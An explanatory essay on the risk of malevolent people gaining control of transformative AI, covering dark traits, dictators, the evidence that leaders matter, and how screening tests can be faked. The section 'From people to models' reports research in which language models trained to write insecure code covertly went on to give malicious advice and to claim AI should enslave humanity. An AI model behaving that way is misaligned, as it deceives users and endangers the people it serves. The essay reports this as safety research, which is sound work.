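# Keeping malevolent people from gaining control over transformative AI

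## What malevolence means and why control over AI raises the stakes

Malevolent people, meaning those who are unusually callous, manipulative or sadistic, are dangerous when they gain power. They are more dangerous if they control transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argued that such people have often led states and done enormous damage, and that advanced technology could make future damage permanent. They wrote for the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

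Althaus's part of the work was funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that began in 2013 as a volunteer effort and, according to its *Transparency* page, ran as a project of a Swiss foundation until the end of 2021. Most organisations concerned with the far future worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. CLR concentrates on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People who enjoy cruelty are an obvious possible cause of such suffering.

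### The traits

Malevolence here means a tendency to disvalue, or to fail to value, other people's well-being. That wording comes from a 2024 follow-up, *What is malevolence?*; the original paper approached the idea through the "Dark Tetrad", four personality traits that psychologists have studied at length:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little interest in whether it is right.
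- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a great need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and an absence of guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's pain.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. In 2018 the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed that a single "Dark Factor", or D, lies behind the pattern. D is modelled on g, the general factor of intelligence, which statistically summarises the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. D summarises the same sort of tendency among harmful traits. It is roughly a readiness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, or to hurt them for its own sake, together with beliefs that make this seem justified. Like any summary, it loses detail. A spiteful man who will accept a loss to see a rival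 suffer could have the same D score as a swindler who would rather go unnoticed, but guarding against them would require quite different measures.

Althaus and Baumann treat malevolence as a matter of degree, like extraversion, and keep the word "malevolent" for people with at least some strongly elevated traits. Of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries who answered a D questionnaire, about 21 per cent agreed that they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked got two. Presumably very few of them would torture anybody. On this view, someone with real moral convictions, or a record of real generosity, can still be dangerous. As *What is malevolence?* points out, Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for a cause he seems to have believed in.

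### Why the calm type is worse

People often picture a psychopath as a violent criminal, and the standard measure of psychopathy partly reflects that picture. Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised has 20 items in two groups. Factor 1 covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt. Factor 2 covers impulsivity, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. People who score high on both tend to harm those around them, but they also tend to damage their own prospects. The impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy is associated with imprisonment, psychiatric admission and homelessness, which make it harder to reach high office.

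A person with the cruelty and guile of factor 1 but without factor 2 has ordinary self-control, so he can wait, plan, keep allies and avoid arrest. This combination can be called "strategic malevolence", and Althaus and Baumann think it is probably more dangerous than scoring high on both factors. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, but strategically malevolent people tend to stay out of prison, and they don't see therapists because they have no problem they want help with. The research is therefore thinnest on the people this argument concerns, and any test that relies on honest answers will also have trouble identifying them.

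The two groups of features tend to occur together. *What is malevolence?* treats this as mildly reassuring, because many callous people are also too reckless to get far. But some callous people are not reckless, and competition for power may well favor them.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the case runs as follows.

1. People with strongly malevolent traits want power more than most people do, and they often get it.
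2. A leader's character makes a substantial difference to how much harm his or her rule does.
3. Advanced AI could remove limits that have held tyrants back, among them their mortality and their dependence on willing helpers.
4. So a malevolent person in control of transformative AI could cause an existential catastrophe, an s-risk, or both.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Psychologists can look for links between dark traits and ambition, and historians can ask whether Stalin's Soviet Union would have killed as many people under another leader. Althaus and Baumann's argument requires character to matter a good deal, at least in autocracies, but not to be the main cause of atrocities. They grant that economics, institutions and ideology largely shape history. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as great-power war and the decay of institutions, "fairly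 weak".

Premise 3 is a forecast, and no study of past dictators can settle it. Past tyrants have all died, and their successors softened or abandoned most of their projects. They also needed soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom might refuse an order or join a plot. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that reliably did what he wanted and the means to escape death by uploading his mind to a computer. His rule could become permanent, an example of "lock-in", in which particular values or rulers last forever or nearly so. That would be an existential catastrophe because it would close off every better future. It would also be an s-risk because nobody could restrain whatever cruelty he had.

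The AI in this scenario works properly. Much of AI safety research is about alignment, which in its narrow sense means getting an AI to do what its operator intends. Achieving this does not improve the operator's intentions, and in the lock-in scenario it makes the operator's rule secure.

Premise 4 also has less dramatic versions. An AI project leader with a large appetite for risk may dismiss warning signs and so produce an AI that nobody controls. Someone comfortable with threats may turn a dispute between AI-equipped powers into a catastrophe, or pass the habit of threatening on to the AI. Some proposals for training advanced systems rely on a human overseer's continuing judgement, which would give the overseer a lot of inconspicuous influence over what the system becomes. These versions are easier to believe because they don't require immortality or a world government, though each could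 also happen without malevolence.

### Who might get control, and why malice is different from carelessness

In 2023 the researcher Jim Buhler examined how a malevolent person could get hold of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's). He named legitimate decision-makers, such as a researcher at a leading laboratory, a politician, or even a public figure whose opinion the developers respect. He also named spies or infiltrators inside the organisation, and outside hackers who steal what they need. The legitimate decision-makers are perhaps the most troubling, because security against theft doesn't stop people who already have access.

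Buhler also gave several reasons to give malevolence separate attention, even though ordinary carelessness could already kill everyone. A malevolent actor may accept risks that a careless one would refuse if he understood them, and may even try to increase them. Such an actor is also more likely to want lock-in, making his values permanent. A developer who builds a badly specified AI by mistake has no reason to make its goals last, whereas rulers have tried to make their values permanent since at least the pharaoh Akhenaten. He suppressed the worship of rival gods and put up monuments meant to stand forever, though traditional worship returned after his death. Finally, malevolent control could lead to outcomes worse than extinction, in which someone deliberately hurts large numbers of people or other minds.

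Buhler added that if an AI built to serve good values gets them slightly wrong, most of the value of the future may be lost. He saw no reason to count on cruel values being equally fragile, since misery seems easier to produce by accident than a flourishing civilisation. A botched attempt to build a cruel AI could still do harm, so keeping malevolent people away from AGI would help even if alignment fails.

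Buhler was tentative about all this. He had spent only a few weeks on it and thought the objections might be as strong as the case. One objection is that ordinary security and AI governance would stop many malevolent actors without anyone having to think about malevolence. Another is that AIs might come to seek conflict without a malevolent person's help. The argument about outcomes worse than extinction holds up best against these objections. It concerns how bad the result would be, and it applies even if malevolent control is much less likely than an accident.

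### Three hard cases

A kind, generous head of an AI laboratory could cause human extinction through recklessness. He might love humanity, believe his product will cure its diseases, and still skip the safety tests. He isn't malevolent on any reading of the definition, so a programme aimed at malevolence would miss him. Unlike the strategic type, he can be persuaded, because he has every reason to run the tests once he understands that they matter. He also has no wish to make his mistakes permanent.

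The definition of malevolence covers people who fail to value others' well-being, so it includes a selfish ruler who has no wish to hurt anyone if he is completely indifferent to them. Yet he isn't the person these writers fear most. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus treats plain selfishness as a lesser worry than malevolence, and he explains why in the discussion below the essay. A selfish man will trade. If the cheapest way to run his AI systems caused suffering, altruists could pay him to use a slightly more expensive method. A sadist wants the suffering itself, so there is much less to bargain over. A reply beneath *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a longer essay on related dangers, makes the same case about "pure conquerors", who would have no motive to torment anyone for ever.

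A reader of the first essay objected that factory farming didn't need anyone who wanted animals to suffer, only people who wanted cheap meat and the technology to supply it. Althaus agreed that suffering as a by-product is a serious concern. Trade also requires a partner with something to offer, and in the full lock-in scenario the ruler owns everything. Of the two halves of the definition, then, disvaluing others is the one that points towards deliberate, astronomical cruelty. Failing to value them is bad in a more familiar way, and how bad depends on how much power everyone else has kept.

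A sincere fanatic may be warm to her friends, honest and brave, with unremarkable scores on every dark trait, and still be totally certain that unbelievers deserve torment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three marks of this outlook: dogmatic certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Leaders of fanatical movements have often been malignant narcissists, but their followers are frequently ordinary people looking for meaning. In a survey of 1,084 people reported in the essay, between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, expressed all three of these views: if hell didn't exist we should create it, evil people should suffer unbearable pain for ever, and at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.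 Expressing these views in a survey is very different from acting on them, but that is still a lot of people, and most of them are unlikely to be sadists in the ordinary sense.

The fanatic disvalues some people's well-being, so she fits the wording of the definition, but she does so because of a belief, and she would probably pass a personality test. It seems cleaner to treat ideological fanaticism as a separate danger that overlaps with malevolence, as Althaus does. Althaus and Baumann conceded in 2020 that fanatical ideologies have plausibly shaped history more than the personalities of individuals have. They chose to study personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies, and partly because people with dark traits are drawn to such ideologies. Those are defensible reasons for choosing a research topic, but they don't show that personality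 is the larger part of the problem.

### From people to models

That same year, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed "Risks from malevolent actors" as one of five areas in its *Priority areas* (2020), with the Althaus and Baumann paper as the only example of work done. CLR now labels that page an archive and describes it as outdated on its *Research* page, though it says several of the areas remain relevant. Two newer agendas cover most of CLR's work.

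Some research concerns malicious "personas" in AI models. A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to go together in the text a model learned from, so training the model towards one trait can also produce the others. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and their collaborators found an example when they trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humanity. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* lists sadism and spitefulness among the traits to study. It argues that powerful humans with such traits can cause great suffering, and that powerful AI systems with similar dispositions could do worse. If an AI is misaligned, CLR would rather it be indifferent to us than malicious. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* also describes unpublished experiments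 on whether training a model in zero-sum games makes it spiteful more generally.

The other agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines as changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either can see that the other has done the same. The demands can't both be met, and the result may be war. One proposed remedy is for both sides to commit in advance to bargain exactly as before but, if talks fail, to accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't have to agree on what would be fair. An agent that wants its opponent to suffer seems harder to persuade, since a real war gives it something that a simulation doesn't, and this is one point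 where the two agendas overlap.

So the worry about malevolent traits has moved from the person giving the orders to the system carrying them out. Althaus and Baumann had already warned in 2020 that training might produce something like malevolence in an AI if it rewarded such behaviour, and *What is malevolence?* asked whether dark traits would cluster in language models as they do in humans. But a model without spite can still obey a spiteful owner, and research on personas doesn't solve that problem.

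Work on malevolent people has continued mostly outside CLR's two main agendas. Althaus extended it to fanaticism, and the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* topic page lists several further posts from around 2024, including one on the prospects for measuring malevolence. Other researchers have focused on how people could seize power. In *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), the research group Forethought sought money for further work against AI-enabled coups, in which one person or a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. Such coups would be dangerous whatever the character of the people behind them.

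## What the historical cases show about leaders' character

Althaus and Baumann build their case mainly on Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The useful evidence about their personalities is cruelty and vanity that their policies didn't require. The atrocities they presided over were among the worst in history, but show little about their personalities on their own, because an official with an ordinary personality and a murderous doctrine could in principle have done the same.

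### Three dictators and some milder autocrats

There is a good deal of evidence that Stalin, Mao and Hitler had malevolent traits. Stalin repeatedly turned on old friends and comrades, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao also gave detailed instructions for torture, and according to a sharply hostile biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, he enjoyed watching it and imitated the victims. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler ordered his men to hang the plotters with piano wire and film their deaths. His minister Albert Speer said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. All three also devoted enormous resources to their own personality cults.

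Some of this could be policy, since torture is useful to a regime that rules by fear and a personality cult helps to keep rivals down. Watching the film again and again had no such use. But the most telling details are also the hardest to verify, because they come from biographers and from former associates like Speer, who had reasons to distance himself from Hitler.

The best comparison in the 2020 paper is between Soviet leaders. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxist-Leninist ideology and led the same party, but they did far less harm. This comparison roughly controls for ideology but not for circumstances. By the time Khrushchev took over, the state had already forced the peasants onto collective farms, and everyone left in the leadership had reason to fear another terror. A leader with Stalin's character might therefore have found it harder to do as much harm as Stalin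 did.

Althaus and Baumann also list five men who rose to power within fairly autocratic systems and governed relatively well: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. They say these men seemed more benevolent than Hitler, Stalin or Mao, but give no evidence. It's a strange list. Juan Carlos and Gorbachev are on it largely because they gave power away. Lee's government held political opponents for years without trial, Atatürk's government crushed Kurdish revolts with great loss of life, and Marcus Aurelius, whose reputation for goodness owes a lot to his own book, spent much of his reign at war. None of this makes them comparable to Stalin. But this is only a list of autocrats who did less harm. To test the premise, researchers would have to score rulers' personalities first and look at the results afterwards.

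Althaus and Baumann acknowledge in a footnote that historians and journalists may, in hindsight, see more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. But some of the evidence is conduct, which needs little interpretation. Making a prisoner's family watch his torture is cruel whatever else the ruler did. Such conduct is decent evidence that Stalin was malevolent, but weaker evidence that malevolence and atrocity go together, because we don't know how many equally cruel men have ruled without causing a catastrophe. Relying on opinions from the time wouldn't do much to correct for hindsight, since contemporaries often misjudged these dictators.

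### Whether it matters who is in charge

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used leaders' deaths from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes as something close to an experiment. Comparing a country before and after a change of leader is usually misleading, because the economy affects who stays in office. Booms help incumbents win elections and make coups less likely. But the timing of deaths like these is more or less random.

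The two economists collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken set aside 28 assassinations, which might themselves reflect trouble in the country, and ended up with 57 natural or accidental deaths for which they could estimate changes in growth. For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then asked whether these changes were bigger, in either direction, than the country's ordinary ups and downs. Their main statistic is:

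J = average of (change in growth)² ÷ (2σ²/T)

If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1, but it was 1.31. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better is σ × √((J − 1)/T), where σ is the usual variation in a country's annual growth and T is the five years on each side of the change in leader. With σ at about 6 percentage points, that gives roughly 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a large effect. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates back by five or six years, and the effect disappeared.

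The effect was 2.1 percentage points a year among 29 autocrats, and there was no detectable effect among 22 democratic leaders. Autocrats who ruled without political parties seemed to matter most, though the sample included only nine of them. Of the three dictators above, only Mao is in the sample. China's growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under him and 5.9 per cent afterwards, with the same party still in power.

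So individual leaders matter in autocracies, but growth figures can't show whether their character does. "Quality" in this study means anything about a leader that affects growth, which might be competence, economic beliefs, or luck in choosing advisers. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and 2.4 per cent after he died in a plane crash and his successor turned towards markets and peace. The difference reflects their policies, and doesn't show whether Machel was kind or cruel. A ruler could also torture people while the economy grew quickly.

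Jones and Olken did look at armed conflict, which is closer to the harm in question, and found no unusual change after leaders died. They point out that wars are rare, so their sample could have missed a real effect. By contrast, Althaus and Baumann cite a study by Gallagher and Allen, who found that American presidents with higher scores for altruism were less likely to use military force. This study is about personality, but it covers presidents in a democracy, and the argument is mostly about dictators.

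Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to economic growth and found that few had a statistically significant one. We can therefore know that leaders matter in general without being able to tell which of them did the good or the damage, even for growth, which is much easier to measure than cruelty.

### Whether dark traits help people get power

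A list of malevolent dictators doesn't show that malevolent people are unusually good at gaining power, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed, as well as the ordinary people who succeeded. Psychologists have better data on this, though mostly from workplaces.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) pooled 92 independent samples. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative correlation with being effective, and a moderate negative correlation with "transformational" leadership, the sort that inspires people. The correlation with becoming a leader was weakly positive for men and almost absent for women. The paper concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders in organisations "may be overblown". In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms were slightly more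 concerned, writing that whatever process selects leaders is failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies.

An earlier meta-analysis of ordinary personality traits, *Personality and leadership* (2002), found a correlation of 0.31 between extraversion and leadership but only 0.08 for agreeableness, so being nice apparently makes little difference either way. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but are no better at leading, and that their extraversion can explain why they become leaders more often. Durham University's *Professor Susanne Braun explores the dark side of leadership* (2026) describes a similar route to leadership, in which dark traits help people look confident, decisive and ambitious.

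A weak correlation can still matter among the most powerful people. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between a dark trait and power is 0.1, that both follow a bell curve, and that we care about the most powerful one person in a million. About 2.3 per cent of people score at least two standard deviations above average on the trait. Among the most powerful, the figure would be about 6.5 per cent, nearly three times as high, though more than nine in ten of them would still be below that level. This assumes that the relationship stays linear at the extremes, but Landay and colleagues found small, consistent curves in it. For effectiveness, at least, there seemed to be an optimal level of psychopathic tendencies, beyond which recklessness and nastiness got in the way. It's also unclear how much of this evidence from companies applies to dictatorships, where traits that hold back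 a manager could help someone plotting to take power.

The other approach is to count how many people are psychopathic. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 people, none of them drawn from prisons or clinics. Their estimate of prevalence depended heavily on how researchers measured psychopathy and whom they measured.

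| Group or measure | Estimate | 95% interval | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% | All types |
| Studies using the Hare checklist | 1.2% | 0–3.7% | Checklist or one of its versions |
| Studies using other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% | Mostly questionnaires |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% | Mixed |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% | No Hare checklist |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% | Checklist in one study, questionnaires in two |

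The last row does not strongly support the premise, because it describes some office workers rather than powerful people. It rests on three studies with 668 people in total: 203 American managers and executives, 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency. Nearly half of the agency's employees held low-level jobs. The students' rate is another reason for caution, because it is more than four times the community rate even though students don't hold positions of power.

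The 1.2 per cent figure has a different problem, which is that Hare developed his checklist with prisoners, and its items include juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. A strategically malevolent person who is careful and has no criminal record may score below the usual cut-off of 30 points out of 40. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same researchers, applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 people and found low rates on all of them, so the condition is probably uncommon however one defines it. These studies don't measure how common it is among heads of government.

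### Whether power or hardship makes people worse

Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, but they argue that behaviour depends on both the situation and the person, and that dark traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime. If Stalin was cruel because absolute power turns most people into tyrants, then a different general secretary would have ended up much the same. Khrushchev and Gorbachev held the same office and did not become like Stalin, which supports Althaus and Baumann's view.

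Jones and Olken also provide a little evidence on whether power makes leaders worse. If leaders got steadily worse in office, one would expect growth to improve more after a long-serving leader died than after a recent one did. But time in office did not predict the change in growth, even after accounting for whether the country was an autocracy. This counts a little against the idea that leaders get worse in office, though a leader can become crueller without becoming worse at managing an economy. Most likely, power corrupts leaders somewhat, and their characters differ before they gain it.

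When a state is collapsing, people who are reluctant to murder and betray are at a considerable disadvantage, as Althaus and Baumann note. This supports the premise that malevolent people often gain power, and explains how. But it weakens the inference that their character caused the atrocities, because a collapsing state is likely to produce atrocities under any leader. Some of the apparent effect of malevolent leaders must be an effect of the instability that let them gain power.

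Those conditions may also shape character. Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, used questionnaires measuring D, the common core of dark traits, from about 1.8 million people in 183 countries and another 144,576 in the United States. They compared the scores with an index of corruption, inequality, poverty and homicide from roughly 20 years earlier (2000–2004). People scored higher in countries and American states where conditions had been worse. One proposed explanation is that people who learn early that everyone cheats come to regard cheating as normal or even necessary.

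The evidence linking bad social conditions to dark personality traits is limited. *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the effects were small, that participants had chosen to take an online personality test, and that the researchers didn't know how long anyone had lived in their country. The study used older data on social conditions, which makes it less likely that the personalities caused the conditions, but a third factor could still explain both. There were also large exceptions. BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science* notes that Singapore scored high on dark traits despite good conditions, and that Zambia scored very low despite bad ones. A separate study of 49 countries linked corruption to narcissism but not to psychopathy or Machiavellianism.

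The study also concerns averages, and dictators are outliers. Still, if the finding is even roughly right, bad institutions both reward ruthlessness and make the people who grow up under them slightly more ruthless. Zettler concludes that reducing corruption and inequality might produce fewer selfish people later on, though a correlational study can't test this.

### Ideology

The 2020 paper concedes that ideology has plausibly mattered more than personality. The later essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts numbers on this claim. Althaus and co-authors ranked the ten worst atrocities since 1800 by deaths, counting only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines or pandemics. They judged fanaticism to be a major driver of eight of them, including the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah waged a holy war in nineteenth-century China. The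 two exceptions were King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attributed mainly to rivalry between states.

Although there are only ten cases, they account for 68 per cent of the deaths in all 116 events since 1800 that killed more than 100,000 people. In the wider data on mass violence, 69 per cent of deaths are attributed to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60 per cent of deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30 per cent, and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

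The authors say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. "Major driver" means, roughly, that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes, so other causes may also have been major. The starting date also favors their thesis. The Atlantic and the Arab-Islamic slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800, and both resemble Leopold's Congo much more than a holy war. An earlier starting date would attribute more deaths to greed and make fanaticism look less dominant. Still, a great many classifications would have to change to make fanaticism unimportant in the last two centuries.

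The analysis doesn't compare fanaticism with malevolence. It sorts deaths by type of regime and by motive, and mentions leaders' personalities only as one of several other causes. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had extreme personalities and led fanatical movements, so the deaths under their rule can't show whether malevolence or fanaticism mattered more.

Althaus and Baumann answered the objection from ideology partly by noting that dangerous ideologies already have many opponents and attract malevolent people. They also argued that ideologies are open to interpretation, so a malevolent leader can make a bad one worse, as they think happened with Stalinism, Maoism and Juche, North Korea's official doctrine. This seems right, and the Soviet comparison supports it. Their other argument was that psychopathy strongly predicts homicide, including calculated homicide, so it presumably plays some part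 in killing on a larger scale. The link with homicide is real. Sanz-García and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 27.8 per cent of homicide offenders reached the Hare checklist's cut-off for psychopathy, and their own estimate for the general population is 1.2 per cent. But while a murderer can act alone, a genocide needs thousands of people to be persuaded to take part, most of them presumably not psychopaths. Ideology is much more likely to persuade them than the leader's personality.

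The later essay is therefore mainly about fanaticism, which in 2020 was mainly an objection to answer. It treats malevolent leaders as one of the things that can make fanaticism worse. Its worry about aligned AI is accordingly broader, covering an AI that obeys anyone who is certain that their enemies deserve to suffer, rather than only one that obeys a sadist.

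## Screening people for positions of power over AI

Althaus and Baumann's most direct remedy is to develop a reliable test of malevolence and give it to people before they gain power. They had in mind heads of government, chief executives and the people whose judgements guide an AI's training. In "iterated distillation and amplification", for instance, a person working with AI assistants produces judgements that train a more capable AI, which then assists in the next round, so that person's preferences could influence every later system. If a jury or a parliament made these judgements instead, its members would need screening too.

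The test would have to be "manipulation-proof", meaning hard for the person taking it to game. *What is malevolence?* acknowledges that no such test exists.

### Why suspicion isn't enough

One argument for testing people is that unaided judgement has failed before. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Many famous intellectuals, including Shaw, Wells and Sartre, praised authoritarian leaders.

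These anecdotes are fairly weak evidence. As Althaus and Baumann point out, statesmen may say such things to hold an alliance together. Chamberlain and Truman were also dealing with men who already ruled, and neither could have kept them out of office.

Many people suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, and Althaus and Baumann suggest why this didn't help. Anyone who said so risked reprisals, and without objective evidence others could dismiss the charge as slander. People willing to oppose a leader if enough others joined them couldn't tell whether enough would. A test that everyone trusted could make a leader's malevolence common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too. Opposition would then be much less risky.

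Stalin's career suggests that evidence of bad character may not be enough to keep someone out of power. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note saying that Stalin was too rude to be general secretary and that the party should find a way to remove him. Delegates to the 1924 party congress heard the note, but Stalin kept his job, partly because his colleagues were more afraid of Trotsky. A test result might have been harder to explain away than a complaint from a sick man whose wife Stalin had recently insulted, but it wouldn't have made anyone less afraid of Trotsky.

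### How people could beat the tests

Most measures of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, and people can lie in both. The psychologists Bojana Dinić and Irena Boskovic had 104 people in Serbia fill in a Dark Tetrad questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if they were applying for a job. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) reports that psychopathy and sadism scores fell when people were trying to impress. Narcissism scores rose, perhaps because confidence seems attractive in an applicant, and Machiavellianism scores didn't change. The more Machiavellian participants also exaggerated their warmth and good behaviour less, possibly because they knew that overdoing it would look suspicious. The sample was small and mostly young women, but we would expect this sort of restraint from someone who is strategically malevolent.

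Faking also seems to matter in real hiring. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues pooled studies of how well personality tests predict what employers want to know. In matched studies, the correlation was 0.27 when little depended on the result and 0.12 when a job depended on it. The share of variation that the test accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, therefore dropped from about 7 per cent to 1.4 per cent. In unmatched studies the gap was much smaller, at 0.17 against 0.13.

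Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) are more positive in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*. They agree that faking makes the tests less valid, but conclude that the tests still have useful predictive power. That may be enough for an employer who wants slightly better staff on average, but it's less reassuring when the aim is to catch a few dangerous people who are probably among the best fakers. Testers also can't allow for faking just by moving the pass mark, because some people fake more than others. In *Testing personality in student selection*, Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025) compared applicants' answers in a low-stakes setting and in real selection for teacher training, and found that applicants' dispositions predicted how much they faked.

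One countermeasure to faking is the forced-choice questionnaire, in which people choose between statements that seem about equally good or equally bad. *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* applied this format to dark traits, which people have more reason to hide than ordinary ones. Dunlop and colleagues warn that many such methods have practical or statistical drawbacks, and that generative AI may become a tool for faking. In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT, without coaching, didn't consistently fake better than working adults. But today's models are far more capable, and some leaders of the companies that make them are among the people one would most want to test.

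Some people wouldn't need to lie to pass screening. Narcissists often believe what they say about themselves, according to *What is malevolence?*, so a would-be tyrant might sincerely say that he only wants to save the world.

An alternative is to ask people who know the candidate. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, had 834 students rate either themselves or an imagined friend. Some answered honestly, some tried to win a desirable job, and some tried to avoid an undesirable one. Students who faked their answers made the friend look better by up to 1.35 standard deviations and worse by up to 3.70, depending on the scale. One measure of Machiavellianism moved in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected, so people don't always know which answers count against them. Real colleagues may be more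 scrupulous, but a rival could do a lot of damage to a candidate's ratings. The candidate may also have charmed his friends, and his subordinates may be afraid of him. Reports by colleagues are therefore likely to work better early in a career, before the candidate has much power over the people giving them.

Background checks cover what someone has done. For a top-secret clearance in the United States, investigators interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours and review medical and psychiatric records. Conduct over twenty years is harder to fake than answers given in one afternoon. But a careful person may have a clean record, and people change. For example, Beant Singh guarded Indira Gandhi for years before he helped to assassinate her.

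Performance tests put people in a situation where their behaviour reveals the trait, ideally without their knowing what the test is for. Some police forces do this secretly, for example by having a stranger hand an officer a wallet full of cash. This tests whether the officer is honest when he thinks nobody is watching, and a dishonest officer can pass only by guessing that it's a test or by always behaving well. A convincing opportunity to take over a country would be much harder to stage. Althaus and Baumann looked briefly at the research on laboratory versions and found that the few existing tests seemed to have low validity.

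A brain scan might show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, at seeing another person in pain, and this might be harder to fake than an answer on a form. An MRI machine costs up to about $3 million, which is affordable if only a few dozen people need testing. Calibration is a bigger problem than cost, because researchers would have to calibrate the scan on known psychopaths, few of whom are the strategic type.

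The result also depends on which reaction the scan looks for. *Reimagining malevolence*, an essay on the EA Forum, discusses Reinhard Heydrich, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, who seems to have been extremely cold but not especially sadistic or vengeful. He might have passed a test for enjoyment of cruelty but failed one for lack of distress, which many surgeons might also fail because they have learned to stay calm around pain.

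### What a flag would mean

Even a good test will flag many harmless people if most of the people who take it are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people apply for sensitive posts and 4.5 per cent of them are malevolent. The test catches 80 per cent of the malevolent applicants and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The first row of the table shows the result. In the second row, faking halves the detection rate. The last two rows use the lowest and highest prevalence estimates for psychopathy discussed earlier.

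| Malevolent applicants | Detection rate | Malevolent people flagged | Other people flagged | Flags that are correct | Malevolent people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 80% | 36 | 96 | 27% | 9 |
| 4.5% | 40% | 18 | 96 | 16% | 27 |
| 1.2% | 80% | 10 | 99 | 9% | 2 |
| 12.9% | 80% | 103 | 87 | 54% | 26 |

In the first case, nearly three-quarters of the people flagged are not malevolent. A follow-up test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the original test. It would flag 29 of the 36 malevolent people again but only about 10 of the other 96, so about three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. But someone who lied successfully on one questionnaire would probably do so on another, so the follow-up should be a different kind of check, such as a background investigation.

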